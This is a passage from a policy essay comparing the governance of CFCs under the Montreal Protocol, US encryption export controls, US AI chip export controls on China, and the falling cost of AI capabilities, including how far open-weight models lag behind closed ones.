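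### The unexpected rise in CFC-11

By 2010 countries were reporting almost no production of CFC-11, which manufacturers had used mainly to make foam. Scientists could check these reports by measuring the gas in the air. Sunlight destroys a known fraction of it each year, so if the total falls by less than that amount, new emissions must have made up the difference. In the decade before 2012, natural processes removed roughly 100,000 tonnes a year, but the total fell by only about half of that. Leaks, largely from old foam and refrigerators, replaced the other half.

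Those leaks should have dwindled, but Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in 2018 that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly 25%, after 2012. Old equipment could not easily explain the rise, so somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

Stations on islands in South Korea and Japan helped to find the source by recording bursts of CFC-11 when the wind blew from China. Researchers used weather models to trace the air back, and estimated that annual emissions from eastern China had grown by about 7,000 tonnes, mostly in Shandong and Hebei provinces. Chinese foam makers told undercover investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better.

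The Chinese government inspected foam makers and closed illegal plants. Global emissions fell to about 45,000 tonnes (±10,000) a year in 2019 and 2020, according to NOAA, which attributes about 60% of the fall (±30 percentage points) to eastern China. The agency estimates that the unreported production from 2012 to 2019 will delay the recovery of polar ozone by up to three years and of global ozone by about one.

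This was good enforcement, but it took several years and depended on having stations downwind, which much of the world lacks. Factories making HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, as a by-product. Air measurements implied HFC-23 emissions of 17,200 tonnes in 2019, while production records and reported controls suggested 2,200. Scientists cannot say where most of the difference comes from.

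Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports the World Meteorological Organization's warning that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing. At their November 2026 meeting, treaty members discussed building more stations and doing more against illegal trade, but the Ozone Secretariat records no decision on either. The members also encouraged countries to share data on HFC-23 voluntarily and asked for more research on it.

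### Recovery so far

The treaty's members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-destroying substances. The atmosphere is recovering much more slowly because the chemicals last so long. NOAA found that by 2020 the amount of chlorine entering the stratosphere had fallen only 11.5% from its 1993 peak. It expects ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 on average across most of the world, 2045 in the Arctic and 2066 in the Antarctic. These dates come from the latest complete assessment, and the full version of NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) is due at the end of the year.

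The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years, which NOAA attributes to unusual weather. NOAA scientists estimate that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air still held as much of the ozone-destroying chemicals as it did in 2000.

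An exemption in the treaty also slows recovery. Since 1990 the definition of production has left out feedstock, the chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals. Experts had assumed that only about 0.5% would leak and that this use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, put typical leakage at 3.6% and found that feedstock use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. If leakage continues at this rate, they expect ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine over the middle latitudes to return to their 1980 level in about 2073 instead of 2066.

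The feedstock exemption lets production continue for uses that are supposed to be harmless, so it relies on governing use, but the treaty sets no limit on leaks. Rules on use also matter for old equipment, which keeps leaking after production stops unless someone collects and destroys the gas.

### Limits of the comparison

A country that secretly keeps making CFCs gets cheaper foam and refrigerators but no power over its rivals, and its own citizens lose ozone protection along with everyone else. Secretly building nuclear weapons or a much stronger AI model might give a country a great deal of power, even if it also exposes that country to the risk of an accident.

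Trade restrictions and payments work less well against that kind of incentive. In the earlier example, a country joined because losing all its trade would cost 10 and giving up CFCs cost only 3. If giving up a technology costs 12, a trade ban alone will not be enough to make the country join, even when every other country has. The fund would also have to pay it more than 2 units, which is feasible for refrigerants but probably not for a technology that a government thinks will decide the balance of power. Companies would also resist more, since an AI developer that stopped building models would be giving up its main product rather than 2% of its sales.

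Slow enforcement also did unusually little harm. Illegal CFC-11 production continued for about seven years but delayed the ozone layer's recovery by at most three. Inspectors might have to catch a secret weapons or AI programme within months, and training an AI model does not release a long-lived gas that other countries can measure.

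## Encryption software: export controls that were abandoned

The Montreal Protocol restricted chemicals that came from a small number of factories, whereas anyone who has a copy of encryption software can make more at no cost. The United States nevertheless restricted exports of encryption for about fifty years before largely giving up in 2000.

### Why the United States treated encryption as a munition

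Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. After the Second World War, nearly all buyers of encryption were governments and armed forces, and the United States relied heavily on intercepting foreign messages. It therefore put encryption on its list of munitions. Americans could make, sell and use any encryption within the country, but they needed a State Department licence to export it. The department took advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications.

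A munitions licence covered a particular product and a named customer, and getting one took weeks or months. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) explains that officials could refuse a licence even when the buyer could easily get the same product elsewhere.

In the 1970s encryption began to spread beyond the military. The US government adopted a standard cipher, DES, for its own sensitive but unclassified data in 1977. Academics, including Whitfield Diffie, invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met communicate secretly over an open line. The NSA hoped for legal control over research, but the committee that studied the question suggested only that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the agency. Export licences gave the NSA a way to influence products instead.

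The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of a report that Congress had ordered, says the controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption rather than stop it permanently, and to let the government monitor and influence what companies built.

### What the 40-bit limit meant

In July 1992 the Bush administration and a software trade group agreed on looser rules, as Reason's *Code Words* (1992) reported. Companies could export mass-market software fairly easily if it used approved ciphers with 40-bit keys.

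A bit is a 0 or a 1, so there are 2⁴⁰ possible 40-bit keys, or about 1.1 trillion. If the cipher has no other weakness, an eavesdropper has to try keys until one works. Each added bit doubles the number of keys. A 56-bit key, the length DES used, has 16 more bits than a 40-bit key, so a full search takes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as many trials.

In January 1996 a student at MIT broke a 40-bit key with a single $83,000 computer that tested about 830,000 keys a second. At that speed, trying every key would take:

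| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 2,750 years |
| 64 bits | 18 million trillion | 700,000 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10²⁵ years |

On average, a search finds the key about halfway through, and the student's search took eight days. Better machines soon made 56-bit keys inadequate too. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

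The National Research Council found no technical basis for choosing 40 bits and thought the number was probably a political compromise. That key length probably satisfied neither companies nor the NSA. An ordinary computer of 1992 could break a 40-bit key in about a month, which made it too weak to protect a company's plans. But Diffie and Landau point out that even weak encryption would have hindered the NSA if enough people had used it, because interception equipment has only a fraction of a second to accept or reject each message for recording.

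Banks could buy encryption of any strength for money transactions, and foreign subsidiaries of American companies usually received licences for stronger products. The policy therefore combined a limit on the product with access restriction. Officials had to judge the customer because the same cipher could protect a billion-dollar transfer or a military secret. This puts encryption in Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone" alongside biotechnology.

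### PGP and the Bernstein case

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without giving a reason. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code, the human-readable text of the program, as a book in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government did not try to stop its publication.

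Officials had already ruled in 1994 that a textbook containing complete encryption programs could be exported without a licence, but that the same programs on a disk needed one. The distinction was awkward to defend, since a foreign reader could type in the programs from the book.

Daniel Bernstein challenged the rules in court in 1995. As a doctoral student he had written an encryption program, and the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the code or even the paper describing it. A federal appeals court ruled for him two to one in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (Fletcher, 1999). The government argued that code differs from other speech because it can control a computer. Judge Betty Fletcher answered that programmers write source code for people to read, and that cryptographers use it to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The court held the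 licensing system unconstitutional because officials had almost unlimited discretion, could delay indefinitely and did not have to justify a refusal in court.

The ruling set no lasting precedent because the court withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government loosened the rules before that rehearing took place. The press release *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003) reports that the case ended after a government lawyer said officials would not enforce several of the remaining rules. In LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein cryptography case is dismissed*, Peter Junger argues that the leading precedent is his own similar case, in which another appeals court held that the US Constitution protects computer programs as speech.

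### The Clipper chip

The government also tried to allow strong encryption as long as it could still read people's messages. In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary phone calls. According to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), officials feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the NSA hurriedly designed an alternative, the Clipper chip, and persuaded AT&T to switch. Companies that used the chip could export their products freely.

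The Clipper chip used 80-bit keys. At the start of each call, the chip sent an encrypted copy of the key for that call. To decrypt the copy, investigators needed a second key, unique to that chip. Two agencies each held half of that key and would release their halves for an authorised wiretap.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, found that the chip did not check the copy of the key thoroughly enough. A user could send a worthless copy and still make an encrypted call, so criminals could have used the NSA's own cipher without the police being able to listen. Critics also doubted that criminals would buy a phone that the government had announced it could tap, and they worried that someone would steal the stored keys.

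The Clipper chip was an attempt to govern how encryption was used, and it failed mainly because hardly anyone wanted it. AT&T was the only company that made a full product with the chip. Each unit cost over $1,000, and the government had to promise to buy a large number. A safeguard that users dislike can work only if they cannot easily replace the product it comes in, and users could replace Clipper with free software.

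### How the controls ended

By March 1996 the security company Trusted Information Systems had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide, and an earlier tally included 450 from outside the United States. In *International Cryptography*, Schneier (1999) complains that officials first said there were no foreign products and then, when surveys found hundreds, said the products were no good. The later claim had some truth to it, because the National Research Council read brochures for several foreign products and found serious flaws, such as keys short enough to guess. But the Council had no reason to think that comparable American products were more secure.

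The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. Thirteen of the 16 members of the council's panel had security clearances, and many opponents of export controls had expected the panel to side with the government. The report found that export controls could slow the spread of products but "cannot contain the diffusion of knowledge". It recommended relaxing the controls without abolishing them and, according to Washington Technology's *NRC Recommendations Could Enhance Security* (1996), punishing the criminal use of encryption.

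The government relaxed the controls in stages. In late 1996 it moved most encryption off the munitions list and offered to let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to build in a way to recover keys. It dropped that condition in 1998, but by then customers wanted 128-bit products. In September 1999, with a bill to loosen the controls heading for a vote in the House of Representatives, Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would make much the same changes by regulation. From January 2000 companies could export retail products with keys of any length after a single technical review. Many sales to foreign governments still needed a licence.

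The most obvious reason for this retreat was the internet, because online shops needed encryption. Diffie and Landau add several others. Volunteers around the world were writing open-source software, so there was often no single company to license. European governments had become less cooperative after learning how widely the United States spied on their communications. The US military also wanted to buy ordinary commercial software, which would be secure enough only if the industry had a reason to make it so.

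The government's public case for the controls may also have weakened support for them. Officials talked about terrorists and drug dealers, although most American interception targeted other countries. Their proposals gradually shifted towards court-ordered access to individual suspects' messages. That suited the police but did little for intelligence agencies that wanted to scan foreign traffic in bulk, and those agencies became less eager to defend the policy.

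### What the controls achieved

Diffie and Landau judge that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. But few private customers wanted encryption for much of that time, so the 1990s are a better test.

In the 1990s the controls did little to stop determined users. Major powers wrote their own ciphers, and anyone with an internet connection could download PGP. But most people used whatever encryption came with their browser or office software. American companies dominated that market, sold about half their products abroad and found it expensive to maintain two versions. Netscape's boxed browser, sold in North America, supported 128-bit keys, while the version on its website was limited to 40 bits because foreigners could download it. Far more Americans used the downloadable version, so the export rules weakened encryption within the United States, where strong encryption was legal.

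The National Research Council concluded that the controls had slowed the use of encryption worldwide, but it warned that Americans were not using it much either, so lack of interest might explain part of the delay. The comparison with Americans probably understates the effect, since the controls also held back products sold to them. The controls cannot explain the whole delay, because encrypted pages did not make up half of web browsing until about 2017, long after the rules had changed. But they probably delayed encryption by several years, because engineers were designing the foundations of the web in the 1990s and, as Blaze notes, users have lived with the resulting security ever since.

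Export-grade encryption also outlasted the rules that created it. To qualify for easy export, software had to limit the keys used in its public-key step to 512 bits. Public keys have to be longer because there are faster ways to attack them than trying every key. Many websites and browsers still supported these weak settings long after 2000. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker who could intercept a connection could make current software use them, and modern computers could break the old keys in hours. The NSA's public website was among those at risk.

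Most of the intelligence the United States gained from the delay is secret, so outsiders cannot weigh it against these harms. The countries that mattered most to the NSA were also best able to do without American software.

### Governing use instead

Since 2000, democracies have mostly let people use strong encryption and looked for other ways to read suspects' messages. Courts can order a company to hand over data, which works if the company holds the keys. Police can also break into a suspect's device, which is known as lawful hacking. In 2020 French and Dutch police broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals, and the messages they read led to thousands of arrests. Hacking takes effort for each target, which discourages mass surveillance. But hacking often depends on flaws that the manufacturer has not fixed, so the police have a reason to keep quiet about weaknesses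 that endanger other people who use the same devices.

Governments can also require companies to keep their services accessible to investigators. A 1994 US law made telephone companies build wiretapping capability into their networks. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 lets ministers issue a "technical capability notice", a secret order requiring a company to maintain its ability to help investigators.

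Britain used this power against Apple. Apple's Advanced Data Protection keeps the keys to most of a customer's iCloud data on the customer's devices, so Apple cannot read the data even under a court order. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Britain had demanded access to such data for users anywhere in the world. Later that month Apple withdrew the feature from Britain. Apple says it has never built "a backdoor or master key" and never will. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that Britain had replaced the order with one covering only British users, according to *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* by Privacy International, a campaign group.

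The UK government refused to say whether it had served Apple with a notice until a tribunal confirmed on 19 November 2026 that it had. A government spokesperson quoted in Martin (2026), *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, compared accessing online data to searching a home with a judge's authorisation, and said the notice only required Apple to maintain an ability it already had. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that Apple questions whether the law lets ministers regulate a company's security features at all. The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful, and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027.

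The order's main visible effect has been to remove a product from the British market, although Britain presents it as governing use. It also has the same weakness as the export controls, because a government can pressure a large company with customers to lose, but a careful criminal can encrypt files with free software before uploading them. Officials from GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA, argued in 2018 that most criminals would not bother to switch services. If they are right, the police would gain a good deal from access, though law-abiding customers would lose protection against hackers.

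### What AI models have in common with encryption

Encryption software was hard to control because copying it cost nothing, the mathematics was public, foreign companies could supply it, and businesses badly wanted it. AI model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, share most of these features. They are files, so nobody can recall them once a company publishes them or a thief leaks them. Developers in several countries already release open-weight models, and commercial demand for AI is far greater than demand for encryption was in 1992.

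The methods behind AI, like those behind encryption, are largely public. But a good programmer with a textbook can write a strong encryption program on an ordinary computer, while training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which governments can try to control. A developer can also keep a model's weights secret and sell access over the internet, which gives a government a company to regulate, as Britain has with Apple. Regulating that company achieves less if someone else publishes a model that is nearly as good.

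Fletcher's reasoning in the Bernstein case would protect AI research papers and training code better than weights, because people can read source code but can't learn much directly from reading billions of numbers. An American law against publishing weights might therefore survive a challenge that would defeat a law against publishing research, though a court could find other reasons to treat weights as speech.

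Failed controls on AI could also do more harm than failed controls on encryption. Encryption mainly protects people, so when the controls collapsed, intelligence agencies lost some access but shoppers, banks and companies became safer. The spread of an AI model that helps its users attack others would not bring a similar gain in safety.

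## AI chips: restricting China's access to hardware

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, whereas anyone can copy encryption software. Since October 2022 the United States has used this chokepoint to limit the computing power, or compute, available to Chinese AI developers. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, explained the aim in December 2023, saying that the United States was a couple of years ahead and "No way are we going to let them catch up" (quoted by the Washington think tank CSIS, 2025).

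### Why chips are a chokepoint

Training an AI model takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, which developers divide among many chips. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, according to the research group Epoch AI. The chips constantly exchange results, so the speed of training depends on the speed of the links between them as well as the speed of each chip.

The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. TSMC relies on lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced kind. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States supplied practically all of it in 2023.

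CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes three layers of American controls. The first covers chips, the second the software and machines China would need to make its own chips, and the third the parts it would need to build those machines. The United States also claims authority over many foreign products made with American technology, and Japan and the Netherlands have adopted similar limits.

In 2023 the Chinese company Huawei sold a phone with a chip two generations beyond what the controls were meant to allow. SMIC, which made the chip, used older lithography machines and printed each complex pattern in several passes. This is slower and more expensive, and Epoch AI expects this method to keep SMIC well behind TSMC until at least 2030.

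### Chips designed to fit under the limits

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, rates chips by "total processing performance". A chip's score is how many trillion operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800.

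The October 2022 rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia kept the processors of its A100 and H100 chips, slowed the links, and sold the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800. A year later BIS dropped the link test, which ended those sales. It also began to consider a chip's score divided by its area, so that companies could not escape the rule by selling smaller chips. Raimondo warned that if Nvidia redesigned a chip around the new line, she would "control it the very next day".

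Nvidia's redesigned chip, the H20, fell outside two of the new limits. One covered chips with a score of at least 2,400, and the other covered chips with a score of at least 1,600 and at least 3.2 points per square millimetre. The H20 scored about 2,370, with about 2.9 points per square millimetre. It was much worse than the H100 for training, but it had fast memory, which matters more for running a finished model. BIS did not require a licence for it until April 2025.

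The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that rivalled much more expensive American ones. IFP, a think tank that favours the controls, says DeepSeek trained its models largely on H800s and H20s, which these gaps had allowed Nvidia to sell legally. The H800 was on the market for only about seven months.

### The diffusion rule and the reversals over the H20 and H200

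In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing to most of the world. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes three groups of countries under the rule: the United States and 18 partners were exempt, most other countries could buy chips up to a limit, and China, Russia and a few others could expect refusals. The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced closed American models. In May, after protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

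The administration began requiring licences for the H20 in April, but reversed itself in August and approved sales in return for 15% of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the US Constitution forbids export taxes and that a statute forbids BIS to charge for export licences. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's processing score, in return for a 25% share.

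BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) directed officials in January to consider H200 sales to China case by case instead of normally refusing them. The seller must show that the exports will not delay American orders and that China will receive no more than half as many of the chips as American customers have received. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

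By then China was less eager to buy. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Obstacles on the American side were only part of the reason, since The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed staff to approve sales faster. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company reportedly had American permission to buy up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

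### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could use chips without importing them by renting them over the internet from data centres in countries such as Malaysia. BIS had decided in 2009 that selling computing power remotely was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Diffusion Rule would have narrowed this loophole, but nothing replaced it for a year and a half after its withdrawal.

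BIS closed much of the gap on 19 November 2026. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang. The Straits Times had reported his resignation as Nvidia's chief executive a week earlier, in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide more than 12 million points of processing performance (roughly 760 H100s) to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

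The main rules in force in December 2026 are therefore:

| Transaction | American rule |
|---|---|
| Selling China chips more powerful than the H200 class | Licence required, normally refused |
| Selling China the H200 or similar chips | Licence required, decided case by case |
| Selling China high-bandwidth memory or the most advanced chipmaking machines | Broadly prohibited |
| Supplying a data centre that rents more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute to Chinese companies | Licence required; existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to get one |
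| Selling advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand | Licence required, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers |

The same rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

The rental rule partly governs use, because it lets a data centre own the chips but restricts which customers it may serve. It still does little to regulate what those customers do, so a Chinese company designing medicines faces the same threshold as one designing weapons.

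The threshold makes more sense for training models than for running them. A company that wanted 30,000 H100s without a licence would have to spread them over about 40 data centres. It couldn't link them, because linked data centres count as one under the rule, and unlinked ones would be nearly useless for training a single large model. But the company could run models for its customers from 40 separate sites without much trouble. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train at home and run their models overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

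Rules about customers are also hard to enforce. The Congressional Research Service reports that BIS has had trouble inspecting buyers in China, and a blacklist covers only the companies it names. CSIS describes two SMIC factories connected by a bridge. The rules cut off the factory for advanced chips from American equipment, but the factory for older chips could still buy it. An automated track carried silicon wafers between the two.

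### How much compute China has

Epoch AI compares chips by converting them into the equivalent number of H100s. The available estimates mix yearly production with chips already in place, so they give only a rough picture:

| Source of compute | Million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's worldwide production in 2026 | 23 |
| Huawei's production in 2026 | 0.88 |
| Foreign compute rented by China in 2026 | About 1 |
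| Restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China | About 1.1 |

The third figure comes from the South China Morning Post, as reported by ServerNews (2026), a Russian trade site. ServerNews also relayed a forecast, made before the November rule, of 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The last figure is converted from SemiAnalysis's estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips have reached China, assuming that each chip is an H100 using about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power.

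Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and it depends partly on evading the controls. IFP says Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's computing, from TSMC. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will contain foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as China produced that year, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

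China's largest AI data centres appear to be much smaller than the largest in the United States. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. Their estimate is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, yet they found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed the Huawei site.

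Smuggling is hard to measure. The Center for a New American Security, another think tank, put the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. CSIS mentions reports of single orders worth over $100 million that included complete servers. If SemiAnalysis is right, chips that the United States meant to keep out give China more compute than Huawei will produce this year. The controls have clearly made compute scarce in China, but anyone who looks only at Huawei's output will overestimate how tight they are.

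### How far behind Chinese models are

China's models are much closer to the frontier than its chips are. Epoch AI has put the models' average lag since 2023 at about seven months. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that the lag could grow to as much as nine months, and mentioned export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers.

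Based on compute alone, we would expect a longer lag. The compute used to train frontier models has been growing roughly 4.5-fold a year, so a developer with a fourteenth of the leader's compute, about the ratio between Horinger and Colossus 2, would be about 21 months behind. Rented and smuggled chips partly explain why the actual lag is shorter. Chinese developers also learn from published research and from American models, and they have become very good at using less compute. DeepSeek trained V3 on only about 2,000 H800s in under two months.

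The controls appear to have held DeepSeek back, although the company is often cited as proof that they failed. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on chips rather than a lack of money. Since DeepSeek can do so much with 2,000 chips, it could presumably do more with 50,000.

Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that companies have started to run popular models on Chinese chips. Running a model is easier than training one because it can use fewer chips at a time and tolerate slower links between them. For training, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for at least the next few years, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable. But Hugging Face reports that Chinese chips are beginning to power training runs too.

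### Whether the controls are worth their cost

Supporters of the controls argue that selling chips to China would quickly give away the American lead. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million H200 chips in 2026 would give China an amount of AI compute that it could not produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued that the lead also gives American developers time they could use to build powerful AI more carefully. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in the controls.

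Critics answer that the controls push China to do without American technology. The White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett told Fox News that without American chips, China would develop its own and might pull ahead with a monopoly at home, Semafor reports. But China had already adopted a plan in 2014 to build a world-leading chip industry by 2030. Its reluctance to import H200s also suggests that it would protect Huawei even if the United States sold freely. Still, the controls gave Huawei customers who had no alternative, and those customers now help improve its software.

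Whether the supporters or the critics of the controls are right depends largely on when the decisive advances in AI come. If Epoch AI's forecasts hold, the controls will keep China short of compute until at least 2030, while most of the benefit to Chinese chipmakers will come later. The supporters therefore have the stronger case if the advances come this decade, and the critics do if they come in the 2040s.

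The lost revenue is easier to bear, because Nvidia can sell its standard chips to other customers, who have been buying almost everything it can make. Nvidia still wrote off about $4.5 billion after the April 2025 restriction, mostly on H20s it had made for China, and SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled since the November 2026 rule.

The damage to cooperation may matter more. China has its own chokepoints, and it has responded by restricting exports of gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets. In July 2025 the United States dropped a licence requirement on chip design software after China agreed to resume licensing the magnets. Controls are harder to present as safety measures once governments trade them for magnets or a share of sales. Chinese officials also have reason to suspect that any American proposal to limit AI is another attempt to hold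 China back, much as Soviet officials were suspicious of the Baruch Plan. Keeping the controls does, however, let the United States offer to relax them as part of an agreement.

### Slowing one rival

These restrictions do not slow AI as a whole. Suppose Nvidia can make 100 chips and China would buy 20. Under a ban, Nvidia still makes 100, but other buyers get all of them instead of 80, an increase of 25%. This is roughly what happens when demand exceeds supply, and the condition that H200 exports must not delay American orders has the same effect. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, limited the United States as well as other countries.

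The controls could still improve safety if American developers used their lead to slow down. They could delay by at most seven to nine months before Chinese developers caught up, and probably less, because Chinese developers learn partly by copying and would keep their own pace while the Americans waited. No single company has the whole national lead to itself. OpenAI cannot safely delay for nine months if Anthropic and Google are only weeks behind, so the US government would probably have to make all of them slow down together. So far it has restricted China's access to chips without limiting how American companies use theirs.

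## AI models: falling costs and the time to prepare defences

Chip controls can hold back a country that wants to train the best AI models. They do much less to stop someone from using AI for a particular harmful purpose, because any given ability gets cheaper every year. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that policymakers often confuse these two problems.

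### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

A policy has a frontier target if it aims at whichever models are best at the time, and a fixed-capability target if it aims at a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the American power grid. That ability stays dangerous after better models appear.

The costs of the two move in opposite directions. The compute used to train frontier models has been growing about 4.5-fold a year. Meanwhile researchers find more efficient methods, so matching an older model takes less compute each year. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates of this saving that range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Suppose that a frontier model takes 100,000 chips to train today. With the same type of chip and the same training time, the numbers would change as follows:

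| Years from now | Chips to train the best model | Chips to match today's model (3-fold yearly fall) | Chips to match today's model (60-fold yearly fall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 450,000 | 33,000 | 1,700 |
| 2 | 2 million | 11,000 | 28 |
| 3 | 9 million | 3,700 | Less than 1 |

A thousandfold fall, from 100,000 chips to 100, takes about 6.3 years at the slow rate and 1.7 years at the fast one. The fast rate may well be too high. It matches the figure in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a LessWrong post that one reader said overestimates progress. Even at the slow rate, a government that wanted to block a fixed capability would each year have to watch for clusters a third the size of the previous year's, and a treaty limit on training compute would have the same problem.

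The cost of running a finished model is falling too. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two. The decline is fastest when a capability is new, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. If it slows steadily in between, the cost of a newly possible task would fall from $1,000 to about $3 in those two years.

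*The Price of Progress* (2025) reports a slower decline in the cost of running a model of fixed capability, of 5- to 10-fold a year. It also finds that the cost of running frontier models rises 3- to 18-fold a year, so running costs also diverge between the frontier and fixed capabilities.

But a low price does not make a capability available to everyone. In Roodman and Bye's main example, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. Both prices were for OpenAI models, and OpenAI can monitor its customers and ban them. Developers lose that control once an open-weight model performs as well as theirs.

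### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on 4 November 2026 and matched a Claude model that was then 64 days old. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so these figures probably understate how long the capabilities have existed.

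Epoch AI uses a different index and puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Most leading open-weight models are Chinese, yet these lags are shorter than the seven-month average since 2023 that the previous section gives for Chinese models.

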